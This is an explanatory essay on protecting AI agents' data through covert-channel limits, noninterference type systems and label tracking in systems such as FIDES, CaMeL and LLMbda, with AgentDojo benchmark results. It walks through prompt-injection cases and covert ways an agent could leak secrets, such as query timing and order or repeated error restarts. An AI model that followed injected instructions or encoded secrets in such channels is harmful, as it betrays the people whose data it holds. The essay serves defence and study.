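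Proctor and Neumann argue that practical systems need not have covert channels. They would let each processor handle data of only one secrecy level and confine sharing to specially designed disks and network connections. Resources would be divided in advance, by hand, or after a delay, which wastes some capacity. Millen reports that nobody built their proposed disk server, probably because no sponsor "wanted to give up the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done". Proctor and Neumann's case is strong for resources inside a machine, and an office could afford to give its salary assistant a separate computer. A separate computer would not prevent leaks through an outside service that the assistant has to call, because the service's operator observes the calls.

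### How slow is slow enough

Designers who can't close a channel can still limit its capacity. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the Defense Department's 1983 Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, describes more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers channels below 1 bit per second "acceptable in most application environments". It also recommends that systems be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds. Gligor explains that such records are limited because a program can encrypt what it leaks, and a log may not distinguish signalling from innocent activity.

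The figures are recommendations, and Gligor says that no specific policy justifies the two lower ones. He compares two systems. The first processes 10,000 satellite images of farmland, and a leak of 10,000 bits per second would take more than an hour to release 0.2% of them, which he considers a negligible threat. The second generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, the level at which the guideline starts to recommend records, would leak a key in under eleven minutes. He suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second for the second system, so that the key expires before the leak is complete.

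The time a leak takes is the length of the secret divided by the channel's rate. At 0.01 bits per second, a hundredth of the rate the guideline accepts, a 256-bit key takes 25,600 seconds, or about seven hours, to leak. A gigabyte would take about 25,000 years. A single salary below a million dollars, to the nearest dollar, fits in 20 bits and would take 33 minutes.

Rate limits therefore work best for large secrets. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers how inspectors might verify an international agreement on AI by monitoring a data centre's traffic. It proposes tolerating a few thousand bits per second of hidden traffic, because this makes the defences much cheaper. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years, while leaking the 256-bit key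 would take about a twentieth of a second.

Moskowitz and Kang object that capacity can be a misleading measure for a short secret, because it is an average over unlimited time and a short leak happens once. They imagine a noiseless channel that takes 1 unit of time to send the first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero and the capacity is zero. Yet a four-bit message arrives perfectly after 15 units. In addition to the channel's capacity, they recommend specifying how long a message the system may leak, how accurately and in what time.

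Rate limits can still be useful despite this objection, because a secret may lose its value before a slow enough channel leaks it. Proctor and Neumann accept slow leaks in such cases but think the cases are rare. In their example, a channel so noisy that it carries only a millionth of a bit per second can still leak the answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days.

### Watching an agent's tool calls

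Suppose the salary assistant looks up typical pay for various jobs on an outside website. It sends only job titles, never salaries. The website's operator can still see the number, length, order and timing of the queries. Even an assistant that isn't hostile can leak information this way. If it looks up only the jobs that seem underpaid, the operator can learn how many such jobs there are by counting the queries.

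A prompt injection could make an assistant vary these features deliberately. If the operator can distinguish N patterns, the patterns can leak at most log₂ N bits per run. If the assistant may send zero to seven queries, the number alone can carry up to 3 bits. Five different queries can be sent in 120 orders, so their order can carry almost 7 bits.

A fixed schedule might send one query every thirty seconds, starting at nine on Friday. This removes the timing signal only if a query goes out in every slot, because the operator can see gaps. The office therefore has to fix the number of queries, fill unused slots with dummies and refuse extra queries. The software also has to pad every query to the same length, or the operator can see differences in size. The order of the queries still carries information unless the assistant asks about the same jobs in the same order every week, whether or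 not they seem underpaid.

Since the operator can read the queries, the dummy queries have to look real. This is easy for lookups, but a dummy email would still reach somebody, so the method suits tools that fetch information much better than tools that act.

The delay depends on how many calls the agent makes, because an agent often needs the result of one call before it can choose the next. Twelve calls of two seconds each would normally take 24 seconds, but with thirty-second slots they take about six minutes. That hardly matters for a weekly report, but a coding agent that makes 300 calls would need two and a half hours. Shorter slots reduce the wait, but if a slot is too short for the slowest call and the model's next response, the assistant will have nothing ready and will waste the slot on a dummy.

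The office could also accept a small leak in return for less waiting. If it held everything else constant and let the run end at any of eight set times, the operator would learn at most 3 bits a week. Leaking one 20-bit salary would then take at least seven weeks, which is probably too fast for a figure that changes once a year. A 256-bit key would take 86 weeks, and the office can replace the key long before then.

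## Noninterference and the type systems that enforce it

A separate computer and a fixed schedule for tool calls would limit what the salary assistant leaks through load and timing, but not what it writes in the report. To control that, the office first needs a precise test for whether an output reveals anything about the salary file. Computer scientists developed such a test, called noninterference, in the 1970s and early 1980s, and later proved that simple rules can enforce it in ordinary programs. In 2026 a team extended the proof to programs that call language models. The test is so strict that a report that draws on the salaries fails it for any reader who isn't allowed to see them.

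### Labels and joins

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives every piece of data a label and uses the labels to define where data may flow. A ≤ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. The simplest system has two labels, public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high), with L ≤ H but not H ≤ L. A program may then copy public data into a secret file, but not secret data into a public file.

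Labels can also be sets. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and medical data may flow only to places whose label includes "medical". Some labels are then not comparable. For example, data may not flow in either direction between a purely medical file and a purely financial one.

When a program combines data labeled A with data labeled B, the result gets the join of the two labels, written A ⊔ B. The join is the lowest label to which both A and B may flow. The join of "medical" and "financial" is the set containing both, and the join of L and H is H. A finite set of labels with a lowest label and a join for every pair forms a lattice.

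Denning argued that any consistent policy has this structure. If a program may copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, forbidding it to copy *a* directly to *c* would achieve nothing, so the order has to be transitive. If a program could store *a* + *b* in a place where it could not store *a*, it could set *b* to zero and store *a* anyway. The label of a result therefore has to be at least as high as the label of every value used to compute it.

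The same mathematics works for integrity, with trusted ≤ untrusted. Trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data must stay out of places reserved for trusted data. An office could use one mechanism both to stop salary data from leaking and to prevent the contents of strangers' emails from determining who receives a message.

Denning listed confinement among the applications and pointed out that, unlike under Lampson's ban on memory, a service can keep notes between calls as long as the notes don't depend on confidential data. The salary assistant could remember which headings the manager prefers, but not last week's salary total.

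### Explicit and implicit flows

Suppose `salary` is secret and `note` is public. Each line of this program leaks:

```
note := salary
if salary > 50000 then note := 1 else note := 0
```

The first line is an explicit flow, because it copies the secret into a public variable. The second line copies only the constants 1 and 0, but anyone who reads `note` learns whether the salary is above 50,000. This is an implicit flow, in which the choice of action reveals the data.

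Implicit flows are easy to create by accident. *Type-Based Enforcement of Non-Interference for Choreographic Programming* (Bertoni, Giallorenzo and Peressotti, 2026) gives the example of a password-recovery page that answers "email sent" if an account exists and "unknown user" if it doesn't. A stranger can use the page to find out whether a particular person is a customer, even though the service never sends anyone its customer list. The remedy is to answer "check your inbox" in both cases. An agent creates the same kind of flow if it emails an outside payroll firm only when a salary looks wrong, because receiving any email from the agent then tells the firm that a salary looks wrong.

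### A definition of leaking

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer describe a system as a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. A group of users does not interfere with another user if nothing the group does affects what that user sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after it, and let *w* − G be the same sequence without the commands that came from group G. Then G does not interfere with *u* if

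out(*w*, *u*) = out(*w* − G, *u*) for every sequence *w*.

The definition compares what happened with what would have happened if the group had done nothing. If the two always look the same to *u*, then *u* cannot learn anything about the group's activity, however cleverly someone encodes it. Unlike Lampson's rules, this definition doesn't need a list of channels. But it assumes that "out" includes everything the user can observe, and information can leak through any observation left out, just as it can through a channel missing from Lampson's list.

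For a single program, the usual version compares secrets instead of commands. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, states it as follows. Take two starting memories, μ and ν, that agree on all public variables, and run the program on each. If both runs finish, with final memories μ′ and ν′, then those must agree on all public variables too:

if μ =ᴸ ν, then μ′ =ᴸ ν′.

For the office, this means replacing the salary file with any other salary file and changing nothing else. If colleagues would see the same thing whichever file was used, the salaries do not interfere with what they see.

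The definition applies only when both runs finish, so it lets a program leak information by whether it finishes. A program could run forever whenever the secret is not zero, and an observer who noticed that it never stopped would learn that the secret is not zero. Definitions that allow this leak are called termination-insensitive.

### Checking a program before it runs

Nobody can test noninterference by trying every pair of salary files. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) showed how to check a program's text instead. A type system is a set of rules that gives each part of a program a type and rejects the program if the types don't fit. Ordinary type systems catch mistakes such as adding a number to a word, but the types in this one are security labels.

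Every variable has a fixed label, and an expression gets the join of the labels of its variables. For an assignment x := e, the rule is

label(e) ≤ label(x).

This stops explicit flows. To stop implicit ones, the system also gives each command a type that records a lower bound on the labels of the variables it assigns to. A branch of a conditional may assign to a variable only if the condition's label may flow to that variable's label, because which branch runs reveals something about the condition.

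Many later systems, including the one by Bertoni and colleagues, do the same job with a program-counter label, written pc. A computer's program counter records which instruction it has reached, and the label records how secret the reasons for getting there are. Denning credits the idea to Fenton, whose work on it dates from the early 1970s. The label starts at L. When the program enters a conditional, it rises to the join of pc and the condition's label, and it drops back when the conditional ends. The rule for assignment becomes

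label(e) ⊔ pc ≤ label(x).

In the line that sets `note` to 1 or 0, the constants are public, but the condition contains `salary`, so pc is H inside both branches. The rule then requires H ≤ L, which is false, so the checker rejects the line.

Volpano and colleagues proved soundness, meaning that every program their rules accept satisfies noninterference. The proof depends on two facts about accepted programs. First, an expression with label L reads only public variables, so a public condition has the same value in both runs, and both take the same branch. Second, the runs may take different branches on a secret condition, but neither branch can change a public variable.

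Earlier proofs used a definition of program execution that attached labels to the data, then showed that the checker agreed with those labels. Volpano and colleagues objected that this leaves open whether the labels are right. Their own theorem is about an ordinary computer with no labels in its memory, so it applies to what programs actually do.

That claim covers only the values of variables. Denning explicitly left out covert channels such as system load. Smith describes a program whose two branches appear to do the same amount of work, but it took twice as long on a real machine when the secret was zero because of how the processor caches data. A type checker of this kind doesn't replace the padding and scheduling needed to counter covert channels.

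### Safe programs that the rules reject

Consider a small change to the earlier program:

```
if salary > 50000 then note := 1 else note := 1
```

Now `note` is always 1 and reveals nothing, but the checker still rejects the line because it assigns to a public variable under a secret condition. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) gives another example, in which a program copies a secret into a public variable only if *x* is both zero and nonzero. The copy can never happen, but the paper's checker still rejects the program.

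A designer could add special rules to accept these two programs, but no collection of rules will accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Denning and Denning derive this from the halting problem. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If we take any program and add a line at the end that leaks a secret, the result leaks only if the original program stops, so a perfect leak detector would also solve the halting problem.

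Type systems for noninterference therefore check whether a program's text contains a forbidden flow, even on a line that never runs, rather than whether the program can ever leak. A compiler can always answer this question, but the check rejects some harmless programs, as must any checker that always gives an answer and never accepts a leaking program.

How restrictive a checker is depends on its design. Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues (2026) report in *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* that a standard checker applied to low-level code may treat everything after a branch that depends on a secret as secret, and so reject programs that do anything public afterward. Their checker finds the points where the branches rejoin and lowers the secrecy label there. It scales to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library with about 426,000 low-level instructions.

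In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting problem to whether an AI will cause harm, rather than whether it will leak information. If a program runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people, deciding whether it is harmful means deciding whether the computation stops. So no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will cause harm. They concluded that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

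The undecidability result is correct, but it rules out only a checker that lets every harmless program run and stops every harmful one. The argument's broader conclusion doesn't follow. Whether a program leaks is undecidable for the same reason, yet the 1996 type system never accepts a program that violates noninterference, because it rejects every program it cannot verify. A system for containing AI could do the same, or it could use a sandbox, which doesn't analyse the program at all.

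The more serious difficulty is how many programs a cautious checker would have to reject. Noninterference is defined precisely enough that a compiler can enforce it by rejecting any program it can't show to be safe. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harm, and a superintelligence useful enough to build might not belong to any class of programs we know how to verify. That would be a good reason for pessimism, but not a proof that verification is impossible.

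### Leaks through the branch not taken

A type checker analyzes both branches of a conditional before the program runs. An agent may write code during a task and run it on data whose labels nobody knew in advance, so some systems instead use a monitor that tracks labels as the program runs. The monitor observes only the branch the program takes.

Denning retells an example by Fenton that shows why it isn't enough for a monitor to raise a variable's label whenever the program changes that variable under a secret condition. In the example, a secret determines whether the program changes an intermediate variable, which in turn determines whether the program changes the output. If the program skips the change to the intermediate variable, its label stays public, even though its unchanged value now reveals the secret. Whichever value the secret has, the program skips one of the two changes, and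 the output ends up equal to the secret but labeled public.

Denning's remedy was to have the compiler work out which variables a skipped branch could have changed and raise their labels too. This requires analysing code that doesn't run. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) attributes to Austin and Flanagan the no-high-upgrade rule, which needs only the current run. If a program tries to change a public variable while pc is secret, the monitor stops it instead of raising the variable's label. In Fenton's example, the program now stops for one value of the secret and finishes for the other, so the output no longer carries a false label.

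An observer can still learn one bit by noticing whether the program stopped. That may be tolerable once, but not if the program can run again. Denning warned that a program could cause violations on purpose and that its owner could then read the secret from the record of aborted operations. Garby and colleagues found a modern version of this leak in CaMeL, a system that tracks labels through code written by a language model. The loop that restarts CaMeL's code after an error is outside the label tracking, so repeated restarts could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time. They also found that CaMeL's tracking missed leaks of the kind Fenton described.

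### A theorem for agents

Garby and colleagues' own system, LLMbda, is a calculus (a very small programming language designed for proofs) for writing agents. An LLMbda program can send text to a language model, receive the reply, and run the reply if it contains code. Every value has a label that can contain S for secret, U for untrusted, both or neither.

The conversation with the model, which forms the agent's context, also has a label. This label is the join of the labels of everything the program has sent. The conversation becomes secret when the salary assistant sends the model the salary file, and also becomes untrusted when the assistant then sends the outside emails. Every reply gets the conversation's label, because any word in the reply may depend on anything in the context. Any code in a reply runs with pc at that label. The no-high-upgrade rule also applies, so a program can't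 add a message to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret.

These labels depend on what went into the model, not on what the model does, so a reply gets the same label even if an attacker completely controls the model. The theorem therefore holds even if the model is dishonest or incompetent.

Using one label for a whole conversation is crude, because once the salary file goes in, even a reply about the weather counts as secret. LLMbda has two commands that help, `fork` and `clear`. `fork` starts a side conversation from a copy of the current one, then discards it and keeps only the result. `clear` empties the conversation. The assistant could read the salaries in a fork, and the main conversation would stay public until somebody put the figures into it.

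Language models also complicate the definition of noninterference, because the same prompt can produce different replies. Volpano and colleagues noticed that their theorem fails if a program can put a random number in a public variable, since two runs can then differ even when no secret is involved. Comparing only which outputs are possible doesn't solve this. Smith gives an example in which one part of a program writes a secret number from 1 to 100 to a public variable, another part writes a random number from the same range, and a coin flip determines which writes last. Any number in the range can result, whatever the secret is. But the secret number comes up with probability 101/200 and each of the others with probability 1/200, so seeing the result once gives good evidence of the secret.

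Garby and colleagues therefore compare probabilities. Take an observer who may see data up to label *m*. Two starting conversations, C₀ and C₁, are alike for this observer, written C₀ ~ C₁, if they differ only in data the observer may not see, and the same goes for two programs, e₀ and e₁. Let ⟦C, e⟧ be the distribution of results as the observer sees them. Its probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that the run never finishes. Leaving out the program-counter label, which is the same on both sides, the theorem is

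if C₀ ~ C₁ and e₀ ~ e₁, then ⟦C₀, e₀⟧ ⌣ ⟦C₁, e₁⟧.

The symbol ⌣ means that the two distributions are compatible, which requires a third distribution, with a total probability of at most 1, that gives every result at least as much probability as either of them does. Changing the secrets may change which runs finish, but the two distributions could become identical if more runs finished. This property is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

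Suppose the assistant is equally likely to begin a public summary with costs or with staffing, but when a secret salary is above a threshold, the assistant gets stuck whenever it would have begun with staffing. Below the threshold, readers see each beginning half the time. Above it, they see costs half the time and nothing otherwise. The two cases are compatible because a distribution that gives each beginning a probability of one half covers both. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found that this gives the wrong definition. In this example, it would compare a 50% chance of costs with a 100% chance, although the secret affects only whether the run finishes.

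Compatibility limits how much a reader can learn. Let d₀ and d₁ be the probabilities that the two runs never finish, and let Δ be the statistical distance between the distributions, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all results. Then

Δ ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2.

In the example, Δ is one quarter, which equals the average of zero and one half, so the leak is as large as the bound allows. If every run finishes, Δ must be zero and the distributions are identical.

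A more realistic assistant might fail to finish 2% of the time, whichever of two salary files it uses. If the files are equally likely, a reader guessing which one it used would be right at most 51% of the time. Over fifty independent runs with the same file, about a year of weekly reports, that limit rises to about 82%. Runs that LLMbda blocks count as unfinished, so the guarantee is weaker for an agent that often fails its own policy checks.

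The proof constructs the third distribution using an altered version of the calculus that skips each computation as soon as a secret label becomes involved and returns an empty value instead. This version never uses the secrets, so its results can't depend on them, and it finishes at least as often as the original. Garby and colleagues checked the whole proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean, so the theorems apply to the software that runs the agent and calls the model.

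The guarantee still depends on a developer labeling the salary file as secret and putting a check on every tool that sends data out, neither of which the proof covers. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that the calculus treats data sources as part of the program and doesn't model live outside tools in general. To connect the interpreter to the theorem, they also assume that the model's replies follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation and are drawn independently. A model service that remembered earlier sessions would not fit that assumption.

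The theorem does not model time, so the length of a run and the gaps between tool calls remain covert channels. It also does not cover what the model's provider does with the conversation it receives. The secrecy guarantee still holds when a program uses LLMbda's construct for deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted.

### Why a useful report interferes

Let R(s, p) be the report that the assistant writes from the salary file s and the other material p. If the report is to tell colleagues anything about staff costs, there must be at least two possible salary files for which it reads differently:

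R(s₁, p) ≠ R(s₂, p).

Noninterference toward those colleagues requires the two to be equal for every pair of salary files. No report can satisfy both conditions. The same argument applies to a language model, where R is a distribution over possible reports. The report can carry information about the salaries only if the distribution changes with them, and any such change violates noninterference. The termination-insensitive version allows information to leak through whether the program finishes, but an assistant that nearly always finishes can convey too little this way to be useful.

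This conflict is much older than AI agents. Smith points out that a password checker has to reveal whether a guess is right, and that every rejection rules out one possible password. A census has to publish totals that depend on private answers. Even an encrypted message depends on its contents, so sending one violates noninterference although nobody without the key can read it. Smith wrote that secure information flow analysis had had little practical impact despite a great deal of research and two mature programming languages that supported it. He suspected that the main obstacle was not a lack of research or language support, and he questioned whether people want a policy that allows no flow at all.

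Noninterference is also a pass-or-fail test, so it doesn't measure how serious a leak is. A report that states only that costs are within budget fails, and so does one that includes the whole salary file.

The argument applies only where the reader wants something that depends on the secret, and many tasks don't require that. Colleagues may mainly want to know who is joining which project, which the assistant can learn from a staffing calendar. It can write that part in a conversation that has never contained the salary file, and the theorem then holds in full. But if it opens the salary file first, its summary of the calendar also counts as secret, even if no salary affected it. Separating the tasks avoids much of the apparent conflict, but the version for colleagues will still lack the cost figures.

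### Cleared readers and forwarded reports

One reply is that the report goes to the manager, who is allowed to read the salary file anyway. This reply works in this case, because the report has a secret label and the manager has clearance for it, so nothing has flowed to anyone without clearance. If everyone who receives an agent's output is allowed to see all of its inputs, noninterference toward everyone else is a reasonable goal. With correct labels and a check on the email tool, the salaries could not reach a contractor's address even if a contractor's email caused the model to try to send them.

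But the manager forwards the report to colleagues who aren't allowed to see the salaries. If the office's email system carries labels, it will block the message. Otherwise, the colleagues will read what they would have read if the assistant had sent the report to them directly. The theorem still holds in that case, but only because it covers the flow of information no further than the manager's inbox. The model could include the manager, since Goguen and Meseguer meant their definition to apply to systems with manual parts as well.

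No arrangement of labels avoids this problem, because permitted flows are transitive in Denning's model. If salary data may flow to the manager, and whatever the manager holds may flow to colleagues, then salary data may flow to colleagues. The office could give the colleagues clearance for salaries, but then the salaries would no longer be secret from them.

Finer labels might let colleagues see salaries without seeing who earns them. Denning suggests that a database could control names, salaries, and name-salary pairs separately. But colleagues could still work out what the engineer who joined in March earns by comparing monthly totals. Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach doesn't address people inferring unauthorised information from authorised information.

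Goguen and Meseguer allow policies that are not transitive. The office could let the salaries affect the manager, and the manager affect colleagues, while forbidding any other route from the salaries to the colleagues. This is closer to how offices work, and it would guarantee that colleagues learn about the salaries only through the manager, but it would not restrict what the manager passes on.

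That matters less when managers write their own summaries, because they choose each fact they release. A manager who forwards the assistant's report is approving text from a program that has read every salary. The manager can check the figures against the file and delete a sentence that reveals too much. But interference is a difference between this report and the one the assistant would have written if the salaries had been different, and the manager never sees that second report.

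## Taint tracking in language-model pipelines

Noninterference is too strict to allow a report on staff costs, so most systems that protect agents enforce something weaker through taint tracking. A taint tracker attaches labels to data, carries them to everything the running program computes from that data, and checks them before any data leaves the system. Before language models, phone and browser security used this technique to stop software from sending out private data. A tracker can determine which values went into each result of an ordinary program, but it can't do this for a language model, which causes much of the difficulty of tracking agents.

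### Why a reply takes every label in the context

When a program runs `total := wages + rent`, a tracker can record that `total` depends only on those two variables, but a model's reply can depend on anything in its context. If the salary assistant writes that a team is under pressure, it may have got this from the calendar, the salary file or a contractor's complaint, and the computation doesn't show which. Searching the reply for copied figures doesn't help much, because the model can turn a figure into words.

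Costa and colleagues therefore use the same rule as LLMbda and give every reply the join of the labels in its context, including those of the tool descriptions. This rule often overstates what a reply depends on, but it can't miss a dependence if the inputs are labeled correctly.

One useful kind of label is the set of people who may read a piece of data. The join of two such labels is their intersection, because somebody may read a mixture only if they may read every ingredient. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then

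{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Suppose that B is the manager in the salary assistant's office, A and C work in payroll, D runs a project, and K is an outside contractor. The salary file has the label {A, B, C}, and a staffing plan has the label {B, C, D}. The assistant's context grows as follows.

| The assistant adds | Label of the new text | Who may read a reply | Is the context trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
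| The manager's request | everyone | everyone | yes |
| The salary file | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} | yes |
| The staffing plan | {B, C, D} | {B, C} | yes |
| An email from K to B | {B, K} | {B} | no |

Suppose the assistant reads the staffing plan and then tries to email D a summary. Every word of the summary has the label {B, C}, which does not include D, so the software blocks the email. It would also block an email of the summary to A, who may read every salary but not the staffing plan.

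The contractor's email further restricts who may receive the assistant's output. Only its sender and recipient may read it, so from then on only the manager may receive anything the assistant writes. If the assistant then opened a file that only A may read, nobody could receive its replies. Researchers call this buildup of restrictions label creep. The email also makes the context untrusted, because its text may influence what the assistant does next.

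### How FIDES keeps the context clean

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces label creep by keeping restricted data out of the model's context until the model needs it.

In FIDES, the results of tool calls arrive with labels. A label can cover a whole result or a single field, so an email's time of arrival might count as trusted while its subject and body don't. FIDES compares each label with the current label of the context. If adding a field would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees everything else directly. Earlier designs hid every tool result, including harmless information that could have helped the model plan.

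On Friday, the context starts out public and trusted, so the salary file, the staffing plan and the text of the email all go into variables. The model can still call a tool to send a variable's contents to the manager, and FIDES fills in the contents at that point, with their original label.

Writing a report about data requires reading it, and FIDES gives that job to a quarantined model, a separate model call with no tools. The planning model supplies a question and a list of variables. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of all the variables used. A sentence hidden in the contractor's email can still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, but it can't make it call a tool.

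The planning model can't plan some tasks without learning something about the data. If the manager asks the assistant to create a calendar entry for any meeting that an email requests, the planning model has to know whether the email contains such a request. It can inspect a variable, which puts the contents into its context and raises the context's label. FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no before the planning model looks at it, and a policy may make an exception for answers that small.

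Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against the office's policies. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to call the tool and all the arguments are trusted.
- Data may go to a recipient only if its label lists that recipient as a reader.

The rule about readers only limits the damage from a prompt injection, so an office also needs the rule about trusted actions. The trusted-action rule alone would let the assistant send salaries to the wrong people, but only if nothing untrusted had influenced the decision. An office can also relax the rules for particular arguments. For a message, it might require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text, because otherwise the assistant could never forward a summary of an outside email.

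These rules allow the Friday report to go to the manager, because the model chose the recipient after seeing only the request and some variable names, and the report's label is {B}. The check on readers will block any attempt by the model to send the report to D. The model can still send D something that draws only on the staffing plan, even though the assistant fetched the salaries earlier, because the salaries never entered the model's context. The report is as restricted as before, because FIDES limits how far a label spreads but can't remove it from text that a model wrote after reading the salaries.

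### What explicit secrecy leaves out

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property than noninterference, called explicit secrecy. Record the tool calls that the agent made in one run, with their arguments, and let g be the change that this fixed sequence makes to the stored data. Now replay the same calls on a second data store, d₂, that differs from the first, d₁, only in its secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that the public parts still match at the end:

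if d₁ =ᴸ d₂, then g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂).

Noninterference would require rerunning the whole agent on the second store and letting it choose different calls. The replay in explicit secrecy keeps the calls fixed, so it ignores anything that the choice of calls reveals. The assistant could still alert an outside payroll firm by contacting it only when a salary looks wrong. If the tool for contacting the firm takes no arguments, the check on readers would not block the call. Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages, and the proof assumes the model is deterministic, so that it always gives the same reply to the same context.

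The formal definition is weaker than it appears, because the replay keeps the arguments fixed too. If the model reads a salary and types it into an email, the figure becomes part of the recorded sequence and both replays send the same email, so under the definition no information has flowed. FIDES would still block the email, since the text has the label of the context that produced it. But that protection comes from the label check, and explicit secrecy as defined would hold even without it. Garby and colleagues make the related criticism that the property is "weakest precisely where data and control are interchangeable", which is the normal condition of an agent that turns text into actions.

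Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because they thought noninterference would be unusable. It would more or less forbid any publicly visible tool call after any call that might have read a secret.

### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

The quarantined model comes from the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, goes further and has the privileged model write the whole plan as a program before any tool runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example that amounts to this:

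```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

A fixed plan protects the sequence of actions but not the data they use. An attacker who can post in the channel can't add a fourth line to this program, but they might still get the quarantined model to return their own address instead of Bob's, and the third line would then send the message to the attacker.

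CaMeL covers this gap by labeling every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a small Python function checks the call and its labels, then allows or refuses it. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would refuse the third line even if the quarantined model had found Bob's real address, because that address would have come from the same untrusted channel.

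CaMeL's labels are reliable only if the software carries them correctly. Besides the leaks described earlier, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer text, which programs that write messages routinely do.

CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a plan can fail at its last step after the earlier steps have taken effect. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before anything runs. It turns the program into a diagram of possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as one that sends a message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. The diagram includes some paths that the program would never take, so CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan. Rules that depend on actual values or reader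 sets still have to be checked while the program runs.

### What the checks cost in finished work

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It gives an agent ordinary tasks and injects instructions into the data its tools return.

Costa and colleagues ran 97 tasks on OpenAI's GPT-4o and averaged five runs, using an attack that assumes the adversary knows which tools the agent has. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent that puts everything in its context, not counting cases that the benchmark had misjudged, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. The best earlier defence, in which the model discards tools it doesn't need before it starts, let through 20. With checks turned on, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the basic agent.

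So the checks stop the attacks, and hiding data in variables mainly preserves the agent's usefulness. The percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking show this:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

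FIDES did worse on travel tasks because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so variables brought no benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled them. With o1, which reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of them. Across all four settings, FIDES beat the basic agent with checks by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1.

Many of the failures were intended. In several banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the agent can't make the payment.

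The zero calls for some caution because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This tests the mechanism clearly, but an office doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write. They also hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was secret. The results are much better evidence about prompt injection than about whether the salary assistant could do useful work while keeping salaries hidden.

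Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking part of AgentDojo. They paired each of 16 tasks with each of 9 injections and ran every pair three times on each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded, both on the same pair, in which the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a file and the attacker has replaced the file's contents.

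In runs without attacks, the LLMbda agent completed 36 of 48 with GPT-5.2. CaMeL, rerun with the same model, completed 32 of 48 without its policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, turning on the policies reduced CaMeL's completed runs from 34 to 18. The LLMbda agent kept its own checks on throughout. Part of its advantage comes from a permission to mark chosen untrusted data as trusted when it writes the plan. Without this permission, it completed 30 runs instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another. It also implements only some of CaMeL's policies. Because there were only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. The size of the gap between the two agents is therefore uncertain, although the drop in CaMeL's results is hard to explain as noise.

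Two other systems use the type systems of established programming languages to check code that agents write. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, which uses Haskell, resisted all 105 attacks on the Slack tasks, but it completed 8 of 21 tasks with its policies on, compared with 15 with them off. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. The other system, tacit, uses Scala and resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks across all four settings. Garby and colleagues warn that figures from different papers are only indicative, because the tasks, models, attacks and numbers of repetitions differ. Ranking these systems by such figures would be a mistake.

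### How much a fixed plan does without labels

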